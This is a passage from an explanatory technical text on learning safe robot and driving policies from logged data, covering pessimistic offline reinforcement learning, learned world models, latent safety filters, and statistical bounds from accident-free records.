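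Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate two reasons an offline learner falls short. One is spurious correlation, when a poorly covered option looks good by chance, as with the 20 manoeuvres. The other is intrinsic uncertainty, when the log contains too little about the best policy. They prove that a suitable penalty removes the first kind of loss but that no method can remove the second. For one mathematically simple class of problems, they also show that the worst-case loss of their pessimistic method is close to the smallest any method could achieve.

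These results compare policies with one another and do not establish that any of them is safe. If every policy that the log covers well crashes once a week, a learner that crashes once a week satisfies the guarantee. The proofs also require data from the environment where the robot will work, so they would not hold with the new floor coating from the previous section. For large neural networks, the proofs are mostly a guide to design because common shortcuts for calculating the penalty break them, as Jiang and Xie note.

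### When the unfamiliar is safe

Pessimism favours actions with a good record over actions with a short one, even when the action with the short record is gentler. Suppose the 990 decisions had been to take a corner fast, with five crashes, and the ten had been to take it slowly, with none. The numbers are the same as before, so a learner that relied on them alone would take the corner fast. To do better, it would need other knowledge, such as a model of how stopping distance depends on speed. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high.

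Ni and colleagues studied the case where the recorded option is poor. In their two-option problem, it pays off half the time. A pessimistic learner with a large enough penalty always chooses the recorded option, even if the other would pay off every time. Their alternative uses no penalty and trains a policy on many models that fit the data equally well, some of which make the missing option better and some worse. Once deployed, the policy briefly tries the missing option, then keeps whichever works better. It earns slightly less than the pessimistic learner if the missing option is worse and much more if it is better.

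They extended the idea to simulated robots in a method called NEUBAY and tested it on 33 datasets. It had the best average score on seven, although only three of those gains were statistically significant. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour and five of the seven with mediocre behaviour but fairly broad coverage, but on only three of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. Drivers who all follow the same careful routine would probably also produce narrow coverage, so this result counts against dropping pessimism on the dock.

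Ni and colleagues also put a penalty for disagreement back into NEUBAY. The table gives average scores for several penalty weights, excluding tasks on which the method scored zero. On each scale, 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL data (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
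| Robot arm handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt performance, but the comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the researchers first tuned the other settings for that version. The averages also combine very different results. On one dataset for the one-legged robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. On the full set of maze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learned a model.

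The greater difficulty with hazards is that a NEUBAY agent must try an unfamiliar action in the real environment to find out whether it is good. A bad try loses a little reward in the two-option problem, but on the dock we may lose the robot. The method postpones firsthand trial until after training, which makes sense only where mistakes are minor and reversible.

Emergencies create a different problem. The robot sliding towards the edge has half the room it needs to stop by braking, but it could stop on the platform if dragging the crate more than doubled its deceleration. No driver ever tried this, so a pessimistic learner brakes and falls. But a learner without pessimism would have no evidence for choosing the crate over any other untried action, many of which would make things worse. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove this intrinsic uncertainty. Emergencies are also rare,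 so even the familiar responses have short records, and the size of the penalties may affect a pessimistic learner's choice more than the recorded outcomes do.

Too much caution can also do harm. A robot that halts whenever its models disagree may block a fire exit or leave a patient without a delivery. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods, but *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse as the share of random behaviour in a mixed dataset increased. One likely reason is that the expert's actions became rarer in the data, so CQL penalised them more heavily.

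How much caution is right depends partly on what the learner tries to minimize. Suppose a common treatment harms between 10% and 11% of patients, and a rare one harms between 0% and 15%. Minimizing the worst possible harm favours the common treatment, since 11% is less than 15%. Minimizing regret, the greatest possible loss from not having chosen the other option, favours the rare one. It could be at most 5 percentage points worse than the common treatment, while the common treatment could be 11 points worse than the rare one. Jiang and Xie show that these two kinds of pessimism can lead to different choices even in simple problems. They also describe a variant that maximizes the improvement over a reference policy, such as the current drivers' behaviour. The learned policy is then never worse than the reference, as long as the true environment is among those the learner considers possible.

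*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for treating the unfamiliar as dangerous. The researchers trained standard offline methods on dozens of datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. Many of the learned policies still performed well, and a one-legged robot trained this way stayed upright longer than one trained to copy the recorded actions. In a small grid world, recorded runs ended early whenever the agent touched lava. A pessimistic learner avoided the lava whichever false rewards it received, because it gave low values to runs that ended early.

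Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will rarely leave the recorded states and actions if the log covers a good policy. If the log contains only safe states, the learner therefore stays safe even with wrong rewards. This also protects it from infeasible states. A robot sliding towards the edge will soon be in the truck bay, which never appears in such a log, so the learner has a reason to avoid the slide. A hazard critic trained on the same log would rate the slide as safe.

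The argument for staying close to the data works when the people who made the record kept danger out of it, as they often do in medicine and robotics. Li and colleagues warn that the selection of data can also work against what the user wants. The DSRL logs contain a great deal of harm. A learner that stays close to such data remains among states where accidents are common, so it also needs an estimate of harm or hazard to tell safe runs from dangerous ones.

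## Rehearsing dangerous situations in a learned world model

An engineer with a good simulator of the loading dock could try an action that no driver ever took and see what happens. Writing such a simulator by hand is hard when it has to model crates tipping, bags tearing or liquids spilling. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from the record. It predicts what happens next, usually given an action, so an agent can practise in it without risking a robot.

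### How a world model produces experience

The training data are recorded sequences, such as camera frames together with the driver's controls. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next code from the recent codes and an action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the code of the frame that followed. Nobody has to label the data at this stage, because the recording already contains the next frame.

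To generate a rollout, the program encodes a recorded frame, picks an action and has the dynamics model predict the next code. It then treats that prediction as a new observation and repeats the procedure. The actions can differ from those the driver took. A policy can learn from rollouts as it would from real experience if another network scores the predicted states for reward or harm. An agent can also use the model during operation to predict the result of an action before taking it.

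Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before. Suppose the model has learned that braking on the wet floor slows the robot by 1.1 metres per second every second, when the true figure is 1. If the robot starts braking at 2 metres per second, its predicted position is off by about 1 centimetre after half a second, 5 centimetres after a second and 18 centimetres by the time it stops. If it starts braking 1.9 metres from the edge, the rollout shows it stopping in time when it would actually fall. Researchers therefore tend to start rollouts from recorded frames and keep them short.

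### Diamonds from recorded play

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used rollouts to train an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. To mine a diamond, a player must first make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one. Earlier agents had found diamonds only by playing the game themselves, Dreamer 3 for 1,400 hours and a version of OpenAI's VPT for 194,000 hours. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of 2,541 hours of play by contractors, which included their actions and a list of events such as mining iron.

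The world model first learns to predict the video. The researchers then add outputs for actions and rewards, training the first to imitate the players and the second to recognise success on 20 tasks, such as crafting a furnace. Finally, they freeze the world model, and the policy practises in rollouts that begin from recorded scenes. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version learned by imitation.

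Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. The table shows the percentage of games in which the agent obtained each item.

| Agent | How it learned | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, offline version | Imitation, mostly of 270,000 hours of web video | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation of the contractors | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
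| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | The same, starting from a model trained on text and images | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 without rollouts | The same, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | The same, then practice in rollouts | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of practice. Practice made little difference to the easier items, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29% and produced the only diamonds, in seven of 1,000 games. So an agent can improve on what it learned by imitating recorded play without acting in the real environment, at least in a game whose rules never change.

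The result provides much less evidence about safety. The rewards mark completed tasks and include no penalties. Hafner and colleagues report how often and how quickly the agent obtained each item, but not how often it died in the process. An agent that loses a game can start another, so a policy that fails to find a diamond 99.3% of the time still counts as progress. The researchers cite the danger of letting a half-trained robot act in the world as a reason to learn offline, but they did not test whether the finished policy would be safe there.

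The study's choice of training data and its model's short memory both bear on hazards. For imitation, the researchers drew half of the training sequences from successful attempts at the tasks. They didn't use this selection to train the dynamics model, because it would have made the model's predictions too optimistic. When a person attempted 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked, compared with five in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4 keeps a scene consistent for only 9.6 seconds. In a model of the dock with the same limit, the edge could move while the robot was facing the other way.

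### A safety filter that works on predicted images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model to avoid harm rather than to win rewards. Their latent safety filter is for hazards that are easy to see but hard to express as a formula. In the main example, a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks up the bottom of the bag, the sweets are all still inside at that moment, but they will spill whatever the arm does next.

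The first step is to build the world model. For the real arm, DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary images, encodes the pictures from two cameras. A dynamics model then learns from recorded arm movements how these codes change after each action.

Next, the researchers label the recorded frames in which sweets have visibly spilled and train a small network, the failure classifier, to distinguish the codes of those frames from the rest. The classifier's output serves as h in the hazard value, so it detects only harm that has already happened.

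The third step finds the states from which harm is unavoidable. It uses almost the same hazard value update as FISOR, but the next state comes from the dynamics model instead of the log, so the learner can try actions that nobody took in that situation. At the same time, a fallback policy learns to choose the least hazardous action. All of this happens in model rollouts, with no further use of the arm.

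While the robot works, a task policy or a person with a remote control proposes each action. The dynamics model predicts the code that would follow, and the hazard critic scores that code. If the score comes too close to the boundary of the infeasible region, the fallback policy acts instead. The real arm ran this check 15 times a second.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that must steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. After training on images from 2,000 runs of random driving, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 states in which escape was possible, its fallback policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for a learned filter with access to the car's true position and physics. When the researchers left right turns out of the training data, the filter was too cautious,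 classifying states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one failure, the hazard critic marked the state as infeasible at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter based on the estimated probability of failure reduced violations to 22%, but at that setting the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of trials. Most of the world model's data came from the task policy's own attempts in the simulator, so this was not a test of purely passive learning.

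For the real arm, the record contained 1,300 sequences. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person used it to lift the bag without spilling, and in the other 150 the person spilled the sweets. The researchers labelled the failures by hand. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four runs, and in three of those it spilled only one. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

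The filter avoided new spills because the world model had learned from 150 spills that people caused. Spilling sweets does little damage, but the dock's owner would be unlikely to drive 150 robots over the edge to collect similar data. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the world model needs some unsafe data, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict.

In further tests on the same arm, the filter, which had trained on red Skittles bags, also prevented spills from green and purple ones and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

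### Harmless predictions for dangerous actions

A world model may predict a harmless outcome for an action it has no data on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car must stay out of an area that no car in the recorded data had entered. In the model's rollout, the car drives into the area and then jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map. Driving models that erase collisions make a similar mistake.

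This is another case of extrapolation error, but the error is in predicting what will happen instead of in scoring an action. The fallback policy is especially vulnerable, because an action will look like an excellent escape if the model fails to predict its danger.

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, counts unreliable predictions as failures. It adds a group of small networks that each predict the next code as a range of possible values with a probability for each. The uncertainty score is

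u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. When a tomato bounces, every network may predict the same wide range of landing places. The two terms are then equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but familiar. If each network confidently predicts a different place, the average is much more spread out than any single prediction and u is high. The score has to look at the action as well as the state, because a world model often turns an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking code, as with the car that jumped to safety.

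The researchers set the limit on u using recordings held back from training. In the simulated tests, they chose it so that a new run of the same kind has at least a 95% chance of staying below the limit for at least 95% of its steps. The hazard update counts any transition above the limit as harm, so the filter also avoids states that would inevitably lead the robot into unfamiliar situations. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, one version of the filter stops the robot and waits for a person.

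To see how many accidents the training data must contain, Seo and colleagues trained both filters on 1,000 careful runs of the simulated car plus a varying number of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, on which guessing would score 0.5. With no random runs, and therefore no accidents in the data, the original filter scored 0.50, while UNISafe scored 0.84 because it treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Adding ten random runs, so that 0.4% of the data showed failures, raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.93. With 500 random runs, both filters scored 0.97.

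The test suited this approach, however, because the danger zone was almost the only thing missing from the careful runs. States beyond the edge of the map were also unfamiliar but safe, so the researchers used the car's true position to exempt them from the penalty. A robot with only cameras could not do that.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block settled on the bottom one. The table gives results over 1,000 trials. The filter trained without failures used 1,500 successful demonstrations, while the others used 3,000 runs of the task policy.

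| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative Q-learning, no world model | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Trained on successes only, unfamiliar counts as unsafe | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe, random outcomes also count as uncertain | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

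UNISafe halved the failures compared with no filter, but it overrode more than a third of all actions. The version that did not separate unfamiliarity from randomness had slightly fewer failures but often did not finish. The filter trained only on successes did about as well as the original one, so unfamiliarity was a weaker guide to danger here than in the car test.

The real-world test used Jenga, in which the arm must take a block out of a tower and put it on top. The recorded data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, this time letting a filter intervene. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The blocks were arranged as they had been in training, so the result does not show that UNISafe can protect towers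 arranged differently.

### Correcting the filter while the robot works

UNISafe can miss a danger if its networks all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested such a case. A simulated car entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned the old speed, so their predictions agreed inside the zone, and UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its limit until the car hit an obstacle. The new coating on the dock floor would cause the same problem, because the states and actions look familiar and only their consequences have changed.

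Cao and Bansal measure the model's mistakes directly. After each step, their filter compares the predicted code with the code of the image the camera recorded. It uses the recent errors to set the size of a ball around the next prediction, then searches the ball for the code with the worst hazard value and bases its decision on that code. The ball grows as the predictions get worse, so the filter intervenes earlier. With accurate predictions, the ball is small and the filter behaves much like the original.

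The radius of the ball is meant to cover a chosen share of errors, 80% in the experiments. If an error falls outside the ball, the next radius covers 84% of past errors. Each error inside the ball then lowers the share by one percentage point, so four errors inside offset one outside. A separate set of recorded runs determines the largest radius allowed, and the filter starts at that radius because it has not yet observed any errors. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

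In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With an ordinary, imperfect world model, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested. When the researchers mismatched the model's timing or delayed the camera images, the adaptive filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures in those conditions, but it often flagged the arm's state as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled.

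Cao and Bansal had a real arm replay recorded throws of tomatoes from a dustpan towards a bin, in 480 runs across four filters. All the filters saved many of the failing throws when conditions matched the training data. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the adaptive filter still saved many. With images delayed by ten frames, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters saved half as many throws as the adaptive one. Because the adaptive filter searches the ball for the worst case, its total computation took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters but short enough for 15 decisions a second.

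The filter can adapt only after an outcome differs from the prediction. If the robot on the recoated dock first brakes hard in the middle of the platform, the error shows up there and the filter can be more conservative at the edge, but if it first brakes close to the edge, the error may show up only once the robot is already in an infeasible state. This correction also goes beyond passive observation, since it relies on the robot's own actions.

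Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the errors fall outside the ball. With their settings for the real arm, it guarantees at least a 75% chance that no more than 55% of errors fall outside during a run of 170 steps, or about 11 seconds. The limit assumes that the robot's runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts changing what the robot does. It also covers only prediction errors, so it does not bound the number of accidents.

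### Codes that leave out the danger

A world model can predict its own codes accurately and still be useless for safety if its encoder omits information that determines whether an action is dangerous. Suppose the dock model's codes contain position and speed but not whether the floor is wet. The log contains 100 occasions on which a driver continued at 2 metres per second until less than 2 metres from the edge. The vehicle stopped on the 90 occasions when the floor was dry and fell on the ten when it was wet. All 100 have the same code and action, so a filter must either allow them all, including the ten falls, or refuse them all, including the 90 safe approaches.

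Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded actions into cells, each holding similar codes and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If the log above has 1,000 safe actions and no other mixed cells, the overlap is 9%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell containing a hazardous action to refuse every recorded hazard, so it refuses at least this share of the safe actions.

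The researchers compared three encoders in a simulated maze where a ball must reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position changed between runs and was visible only in the camera image. The first encoder was part of an ordinary world model, which learned mainly to predict its next code. The second was part of a world model that also learned to predict which actions were hazardous. The third was separate from the world model and learned only from the safety labels. For each encoder, they trained a classifier and set its threshold to let through about 2% of hazardous actions. Unlike the filter in the proof, a classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

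| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner reached 72% of goals, but 37% of its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1% without lowering the success rate. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts but often stopped the ball permanently.

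Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified both scenes the same way every time, although the block was in plain view of the camera. Its overall miss rate was still only 2%, because most hazards in the data involved walls, which it could detect from the ball's position. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every cell size tested, though the exact overlap depends on cell size and the results come from a single simulated maze.

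Training an encoder for safety requires labelled failures, and nothing in that training preserves information about unlabelled hazards. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting general-purpose image encoders while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance in simulation. But the adjustment changes the encoders' codes, so a dynamics model trained to predict the old codes no longer works with the new ones. The filter then has to evaluate the current state and action directly, without using the world model to predict what follows.

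*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world model as it is and adds a small network that translates its codes. A user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and a filter steers the robot away from states whose codes are too similar to the picture's. Similarity between the original codes often matched people's idea of similarity poorly, so the researchers trained the network to translate them. The network can make information in the codes easier to use, but it can't recover details the encoder has discarded, such as a block or a wet patch.

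## Records in which almost nothing goes wrong

The filters for the Skittles and the Jenga tower learned from records with plenty of failures, because a spilled sweet or a fallen block does little harm. The log of a well-run loading dock may contain no falls. Their absence has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

A log may contain no falls because falls are rare. Suppose one in 100 fast approaches to the edge ends in a fall, whoever is driving. A log of 100 fast approaches then has a 37% chance of containing no falls, but a log of 1,000 would contain about ten, so collecting more data of the same kind solves the problem.

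The other is survivorship bias. Suppose the drivers notice every fast approach in time and brake hard. Then even a log of 100,000 fast approaches contains no fall. A model trained on it will predict that a fast approach ends in a stop, and more data only strengthen that prediction. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes the same pattern on public roads. The drivers and safety operators who record data for self-driving cars resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so even the dangerous moments they record nearly always end safely.

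Such a log correctly shows that fast approaches followed by hard braking end in stops. Errors arise when the learned policy does not brake, or when the log omits what prevented the accident. If a colleague's shout alerted the driver and the log has no sound, the danger seems to go away by itself. Often, other road users prevent the accident. A driver who cuts in front of a truck may survive only because the trucker brakes, and a model trained on many such scenes can learn that other vehicles always make room.

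### What a clean record proves

For n independent trials without an accident, the calculation behind the 26% bound for ten safe swerves becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the accident rate. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is rough for ten trials, where it gives 30%, but nearly exact from about 100 trials on. A thousand clean approaches show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously. For any kind of event they never met in that distance, the upper bound is about 1.5 per 100 million miles. At that rate, drivers who together cover a trillion miles would meet it 15,000 times.

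The number of useful trials is often smaller than the number logged. If 900 of the 1,000 approaches were at walking pace, the log contains only 100 tests of a fast approach, and the bound for those is 3%. A thousand approaches by one driver in one dry week are weak evidence about other drivers or about rain. The formula also holds only if every accident is logged. If the operator deletes the footage of half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

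Most importantly, the bound applies only to the recorded drivers. For a single decision such as brake or swerve, a learned policy's accident rate can be up to C times the drivers' rate, where C is the coverage coefficient from the discussion of pessimism. The bound for the learned policy is therefore 3C/n, and we can't infer anything from a clean record about an action that no driver took.

### Predictions made just before a crash

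The driving study tested whether world models can predict a collision that is about to happen. The researchers chose 100 clips from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos, in which the car carrying the camera crashed. Each model received a single frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move, and generated a 25-frame video. The researchers started the predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact and judged by eye whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it.

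They compared two existing models, Vista and GEM, with their own, which they call the neutral world model. They built it on a general-purpose video generator and trained it on 7,700 clips of routine city driving and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, 6,194 of which showed crashes. During training, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users, because a pedestrian may fill only a few pixels.

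| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions, routine dashcam clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions, routine city driving | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Average score of the chosen path, NAVSIM | 0.637 | Not tested | 0.783 |
| Correct choices before a dummy crossed | 100% | Not tested | 90% |
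| Correct choices while it crossed | 30% | Not tested | 100% |

Vista and GEM predicted more collisions when they started closer to the impact, but they predicted few from any of the four starting points. The future is not very uncertain half a second before a crash, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only 7 metres in that time.

Vista and GEM most often left out the crash by having the camera car depart from the trajectory it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down. Another common error was to have the other vehicle match the camera car's speed, or to freeze the scene, so that the gap never closed. Together, these errors accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In other videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. In one real accident, a van crossed the camera car's path and the two collided. In Vista's video the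 van vanished, and in GEM's the camera car stopped.

Yan, Tang and colleagues had already called this tendency "optimistic bias" in *AD-R1* (2025). When they gave a model a path aimed at a pedestrian, the pedestrian might vanish, and when the path led onto a lawn, the grass might turn into asphalt. Survivorship bias readily explains cars that brake or pull away, because conflicts usually end that way in the training data. It explains vanishing vans less well, because vans do not vanish in routine driving. Some of the errors probably come from a more general difficulty in tracking objects.

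The gap between 86% and 12% is much too large to be chance with 100 scenes, but two features of the test may have favoured the neutral model. First, that model had trained on thousands of other clips from the same collection. A stricter comparison would use the same network trained on the same footage without the crashes. Second, the researchers described the path by the car's positions at four later frames. The timing they report implies about six frames a second, so in the test that started half a second before impact, all four positions would come after the crash. A model trained on crashes could have learned that an abrupt stop in the path can be a sign of a collision.

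### False alarms and choices between paths

The neutral model predicted collisions in 8% of routine dashcam clips, far fewer than in the accident clips, so it was not simply treating all dashcam footage as dangerous. But even a low false-alarm rate matters when crashes are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 comes half a second before a crash. A model that detects 86% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce more than 100 false alarms for each correct one. The test with 100 city clips could not establish a rate that low, because even zero false alarms would leave an upper bound of 3%. Crashes are also overrepresented in the training data, appearing in 41% of samples after the researchers repeated clips of turns to balance the data.

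The researchers next used the models to choose between driving plans. They selected 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving. In each scene, two driving policies proposed different paths and only one did well. The world model generated a video for each path, a detector located the road users in the video, and a formula combined safety, progress and comfort into a score. Always choosing the better path would have earned 0.959 on the benchmark's own scale. Because every failing path scored below 0.2, the averages in the table imply that the neutral model led to the better choice in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%, compared with 50% expected from choosing at random.

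Finally, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a van, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. A person drove the van, and the models later chose whether to continue or brake at ten moments in each of six trials. The neutral model chose to brake at all 30 moments when the dummy was crossing. It made three errors, all by choosing to brake just before the crossing began. Vista usually chose to continue towards the dummy. In one of its videos, the dummy stayed at a constant distance even though the van was moving forward.

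Moments within one trial resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to six than to 30. Six trials without a missed braking decision are compatible with a failure in up to 39% of similar trials. The van approached at only about 2 to 4 metres per second. The neutral model took 23 seconds to generate each video, so it could not have made these decisions while driving. Its single front camera could not show a conflict developing at the side.

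### Grasps that did not happen

World models for robot arms also show outcomes that did not occur. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded real robot arms and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave seven world models the first image and the recorded movements, then compared the generated videos with what had happened. In one example, the gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the model showed a successful grasp. A robot relying on such a prediction could fail to pick up a glass from the edge of a table and carry on as if it were holding it.

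Duan and colleagues scored the results by having a language model check short statements about the real outcome, such as "the banana is on the table", against the generated images. For one robot, the best world model averaged 73% over the first 30 seconds and 60% over complete episodes of about two minutes. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 51% and 56% in the first 30 seconds and between 33% and 42% over the whole episode. The models predicted the arm much more accurately than the objects. One model scored 79 out of 100 for the arm's position and 29 for the objects'.

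About 20% of the attempts in that robot's training data failed or went poorly, compared with failures in about 40% of the test attempts. Including some failures in the record is therefore not enough to make a model's predictions reliable. The low scores show that the models often get physical outcomes wrong, but not how much of the error comes from predicting success too often. The study reports no separate rate for false successes, and it includes an error in the opposite direction, in which a drawer that was really closed appeared open.

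### Accident video and staged crashes

A model has to learn about crashes missing from its own log from some other source. The neutral driving model learned from dashcam videos of other people's accidents. These videos show real impacts and the moments just before them, and using them requires no new crashes. But dashcam video does not include the controls, so the researchers had to estimate each car's path from the images. A collection of accidents also can't show how often such situations end safely. The routine clips supply some safe endings, but the designer chooses the proportion of crashes in the mixture.

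A second source is a simulator written by programmers. For *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a driving world model on about 4 million clips of human driving from the web, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA, a driving simulator. Some of the simulated cars chose their steering and speed at random, so they collided and left the road. The firsthand trial still happens, but in the simulator, so what the model learns about collisions depends on the simulator's physics. A separate network learned to score videos by training on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults.

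Yang and colleagues used the system to choose between the paths of two driving policies on 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes. On their own, the policies scored about 47 out of 100. The chosen paths scored 74.1 when the world model's training included simulated driving, 69.7 when it didn't, and 59.2 when Vista was used as the world model instead. Simulated mistakes helped, but most of the improvement over Vista came from other differences between the two world models.

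Yan and colleagues instead edited real recordings. Their program takes a safe scene and bends the car's path towards a point off the road, a building or the predicted position of another vehicle. It then recalculates where everything would be relative to the car. Training on these examples teaches the model that a wall stays where it is when a car drives at it. Because the crash is worked out from geometry alone, the car passes into the wall, and the edited scene doesn't show how metal would crumple or whether the other driver would have swerved. Even with this limited information, the method raised driving scores on NAVSIM by 1.7 percentage points.

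### Near misses

An accident-free log may still contain near misses. The accident rate equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the share of them that become accidents. An observer can calculate the rate of near misses directly from the log, but can only put an upper bound on the share that become accidents. After 60 near misses without an accident, that bound is about 5%.

A log that records distances can be used to estimate the risk of an accident as well as to bound it. Suppose that in 10,000 approaches to the dock's edge, vehicles stopped with less than 1.5 metres to spare 1,000 times, less than 1 metre 100 times and less than half a metre ten times. The count falls tenfold with each half metre closer to the edge. If the pattern continues, about one approach in 10,000 will reach the edge. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, provides more careful ways to extend such patterns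 beyond the data.

The estimate depends on whether falls have the same causes as close stops. If drivers brake harder when they see the edge coming, falls may be rarer than estimated. If most falls happen on ice, where a vehicle may go straight over without any earlier close calls, falls may be more common.

It also matters why the near misses ended well. A driver who stopped half a metre from the edge because of quick reactions had a skill that the robot may lack. Suppose all these approaches were at 2 metres per second and the robot reacts half a second later than the drivers did. It would travel 1 metre further before braking, so it would fall in all 100 approaches where the drivers had less than 1 metre to spare. The accident rate estimated from the same log is therefore one in 10,000 for the drivers and one in 100 for the robot. This calculation uses the physics of braking, so it needs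 no recorded fall, but someone must tell the learner that the edge is a drop.

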